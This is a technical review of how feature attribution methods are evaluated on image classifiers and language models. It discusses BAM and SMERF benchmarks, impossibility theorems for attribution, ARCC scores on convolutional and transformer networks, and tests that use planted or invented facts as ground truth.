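Whether some attributions count as errors depends on how we define importance. For one conditional rule, 13 of the 15 method versions did worst on images with the large box and the letter B. The correct label for these images is 0 because the large box is present without the small one. Kim and colleagues therefore count the letter as irrelevant. But the letter would decide the label if the large box were missing. If the network outputs 0.5 when both are missing, the Shapley values are −0.75 for the box and 0.25 for the letter.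 Most methods gave the letter more attribution than the box, so they were also wrong by the Shapley definition.

### Whether black backgrounds flatter some methods

The background may explain why the plain gradient did badly even with simple rules. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline always give black pixels zero attribution, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation can give them some. The large box also covers only 2.4% of the image. Half of a map's attribution can fall there only if the box's pixels score about 40 times as high as the others on average, which is unlikely in a speckled map.

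The plain gradient did well on two of BAM's three metrics, so whether it "fails the easy test" depends on the metric.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores generally fell. On the hardest combination of objects, every method scored far below the threshold, even with simple rules. They suggest that SMERF scores are roughly an upper bound on how well a method would do in more complicated real cases.

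That seems reasonable for methods that benefit from a black background, but less so for Grad-CAM. The networks for complex rules halve the width and height of the image four times, which leaves a grid of about 4 × 4 cells, each covering about 256 pixels. If Grad-CAM used this grid and highlighted exactly the right cell, at most 39% of its attribution could fall on a 10 × 10 box, and it would fail. A dog that fills a fifth of a photograph doesn't cause this problem, so Grad-CAM could do better on photographs than on SMERF.

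### From one dataset to another

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, studied whether results carry over between ordinary image datasets. They applied 14 metrics to many attribution methods on eight datasets and found that results, including those of the randomisation test, varied significantly between datasets. They recommend computing the metrics separately for each application instead of relying on published results.

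The true importance of the pixels in these datasets is unknown, so the variation could arise because a method is accurate on one dataset and inaccurate on another, or because the metric works better on one than on the other. For example, sensitivity-n removes random sets of n pixels and measures how well the changes in output correlate with the removed pixels' total attribution. Removing scattered pixels from a large photograph may hardly change the output, which would leave mostly noise. Gevaert and colleagues got a clearer signal on high-dimensional datasets by removing whole segments of the image.

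Constructed data could distinguish between these explanations, but Gevaert and colleagues left BAM out because its metrics can't be calculated for every dataset and model. That is true of MCS and IDR but not of IIR, which they could have included.

### What scores can't reveal about an unknown model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing at revealing how an unknown model behaves near an input. Methods in this class satisfy completeness, here with a baseline that can be many inputs instead of one, and linearity. Linearity requires that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

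The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously around the input and some of the baseline to lie outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. In this illustration, the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Each model is made of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.5:

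| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | Output rises |

The score depends on the models' output at 0, which is unrelated to their behavior near 1. This is why A has the same score as B, which responds in the opposite way, and the opposite score from C, which responds in the same way.

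Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a user who judges from a feature's score whether raising the feature would raise or lower the model's output. They prove that the user's lowest probability of being right across models whose output would rise, and the lowest across models whose output would fall, add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. A positive score for income therefore doesn't guarantee that a higher income would help a loan application, and a score of zero for a watermark doesn't guarantee that the model's output is unaffected by it.

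The plain gradient is an exception for small enough changes, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input. In the example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 1, which correctly separate B from the others. The gradient can still be misleading about larger changes.

The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so it doesn't show how often ordinary models cause the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

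The image result is weak evidence about BAM's comparisons, because each question was about changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range. A map could fail to predict the effect of one pixel and still show correctly that a whole object, such as a dog, matters more to one model than to another.

### Why a known pair of models escapes the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' user wants to infer a model's behaviour from the score, whereas BAM's tester has already measured the behaviour and checks whether the scores agree with it. The tester can do this for any pair of models. With A and B, the tester would find that the method gives the same score to two models that behave differently, which is a useful result.

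Knowing the possible models can also make the inference valid. A user who knows that a model is either B or C can tell from the score which one it is, but if the user knows only that it is a neural network, a score of 1 could come from A, B or many other models.

Integrated gradients can therefore do well on BAM despite the theorem, but a good result there guarantees nothing about an unknown network. To rely on such a result, we would need evidence that ordinary training rarely produces pairs like A and B, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with trained networks are not encouraging.

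They suggest querying the model directly instead. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can vary it at random and see whether the output changes. The number of queries needed depends on how sharply the output can change. If the output can change by at most 1 per unit change in the feature, their formula implies that five random values are enough for a 92% chance of detecting a change of at least 0.01 over a range of 0.05. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries to raise the chance of detection above 90%, so the method soon becomes impractical for images.

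*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair undecided) all at once. For example, if one network recognises wolves by the snow and an equally accurate one uses the pine trees, any single ranking of snow and trees is wrong for one of them. Objects and scenes are independent in BAM, so their order of importance is much more stable than we should expect in ordinary photographs, where they are often correlated.

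### Newer image networks

Yang and Kim tested only ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Vision transformers use attention to combine information from all the patches of an image, and the original vision transformer predicts the class from an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. Grad-CAM was designed for networks in which each cell of the last feature grid contributes directly to the class score, so its results on ResNet-50 may not carry over to vision transformers.

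Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, failed on transformers in which every patch attends to every other. Attention rollout, which follows attention weights from layer to layer, and AttnLRP, an adaptation of LRP, are designed for transformers but worked on only one of the seven transformer variants. On that variant, attention rollout gave stable maps but located objects poorly.

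Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used constructed images to choose a metric and then applied it to photographs, where the true importance of features is unknown. The constructed images had six classes: circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty. The shapes were placed on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for every class, and four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the networks must have used the shapes.

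Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that any attribution to the background is an error, but this is too strict for the empty shapes. To tell an empty circle from a filled one, a network may use the background visible inside it. If the ground truth includes only the outline, an attribution map that correctly highlights the inside will score lower.

They then measured how well several metrics tracked the similarity between an attribution map and the ground truth. Their own metric, ARCC, did best. It is the harmonic mean of three values: the score on the deletion test ROAD, the stability of the map when the method is rerun on an image masked by that map, and the share of the image left unhighlighted. Average drop, a widely used metric, did worst and also gave a good score to a map with a value of 0.5 at almost every pixel.

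These are ARCC scores for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where higher is better. VGG11 and ResNet-18 are older convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer one and Swin-Tiny is a transformer. ScoreCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. "Refined" maps multiply the method's map from an early layer by its maps from deeper layers, while the unrefined ones use only the early layer:

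| Method | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM++, refined | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| ScoreCAM, refined | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

DeepLIFT had the highest score of all on VGG11 and almost the lowest on Swin-Tiny. It also did badly on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the difference isn't simply between convolutional networks and transformers. Refining improved four of the five methods tested on each convolutional network but improved only ScoreCAM on Swin-Tiny.

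It is unclear whether the attribution methods or the metric worked less well on Swin-Tiny. Domeniconi and colleagues report ARCC's agreement with the ground truth as an average over the four networks, which could hide a weaker result for the transformer. Separate figures for each network would help resolve this. Domeniconi and colleagues also acknowledge that their constructed images lack the variety of natural scenes, so ARCC itself may be less reliable on photographs.

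Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, would allow a version of BAM that needs no training. A tester could give one model an image of a dog in a bamboo forest and ask which animal is in the image, then ask what kind of place it shows. The dog should get more attribution for the first question than for the second. As in BAM, the tester would have to remove the dog and the forest in turn to check that the answers depend on them as expected.

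### Language models

The tests of planted words described earlier used BERT and an LSTM, which are small by current standards. Evaluations of larger language models often rely on removal instead. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests attributions on models with up to 32 billion parameters by replacing the most important tokens (words or parts of words) with vectors of zeros. If the attribution is faithful, the probability of the correct next token should fall sharply. But a vector of zeros may be as unfamiliar to a language model as a grey square is to an image classifier. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares methods on six models and seven prompts, acknowledges that deleting tokens can make the input unlike the training data.

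Results don't always carry over between language models either. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) found that for some models, but not for others, averaging the attention weights identified the important parts of a supplied text almost as well as a more elaborate method.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests methods for finding which training documents taught a model a fact, which is a different task from finding which parts of an input mattered. It fine-tunes language models on invented facts, so the correct answers are known because only the planted documents could have taught them. Attribution became less accurate when several documents contained the same fact or when other documents used similar words. Both are common in ordinary training data, so tests without them would overstate how well the methods work.

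The evidence within a document was concentrated in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document diluted it. Changing how the gradients were calculated and counting only the highest-scoring tokens added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found. BAM's region average also dilutes the evidence when a network recognises a dog by its ears alone.

Invented facts could also provide known answers for input attribution. A tester could add a sentence naming a fictional town's mayor to a long prompt and ask the model who the mayor is. If the model answers correctly with the sentence and never without it, the sentence must matter to the answer. The tester could then make the test gradually harder by repeating the fact elsewhere in the prompt or adding the mayors of towns with similar names.
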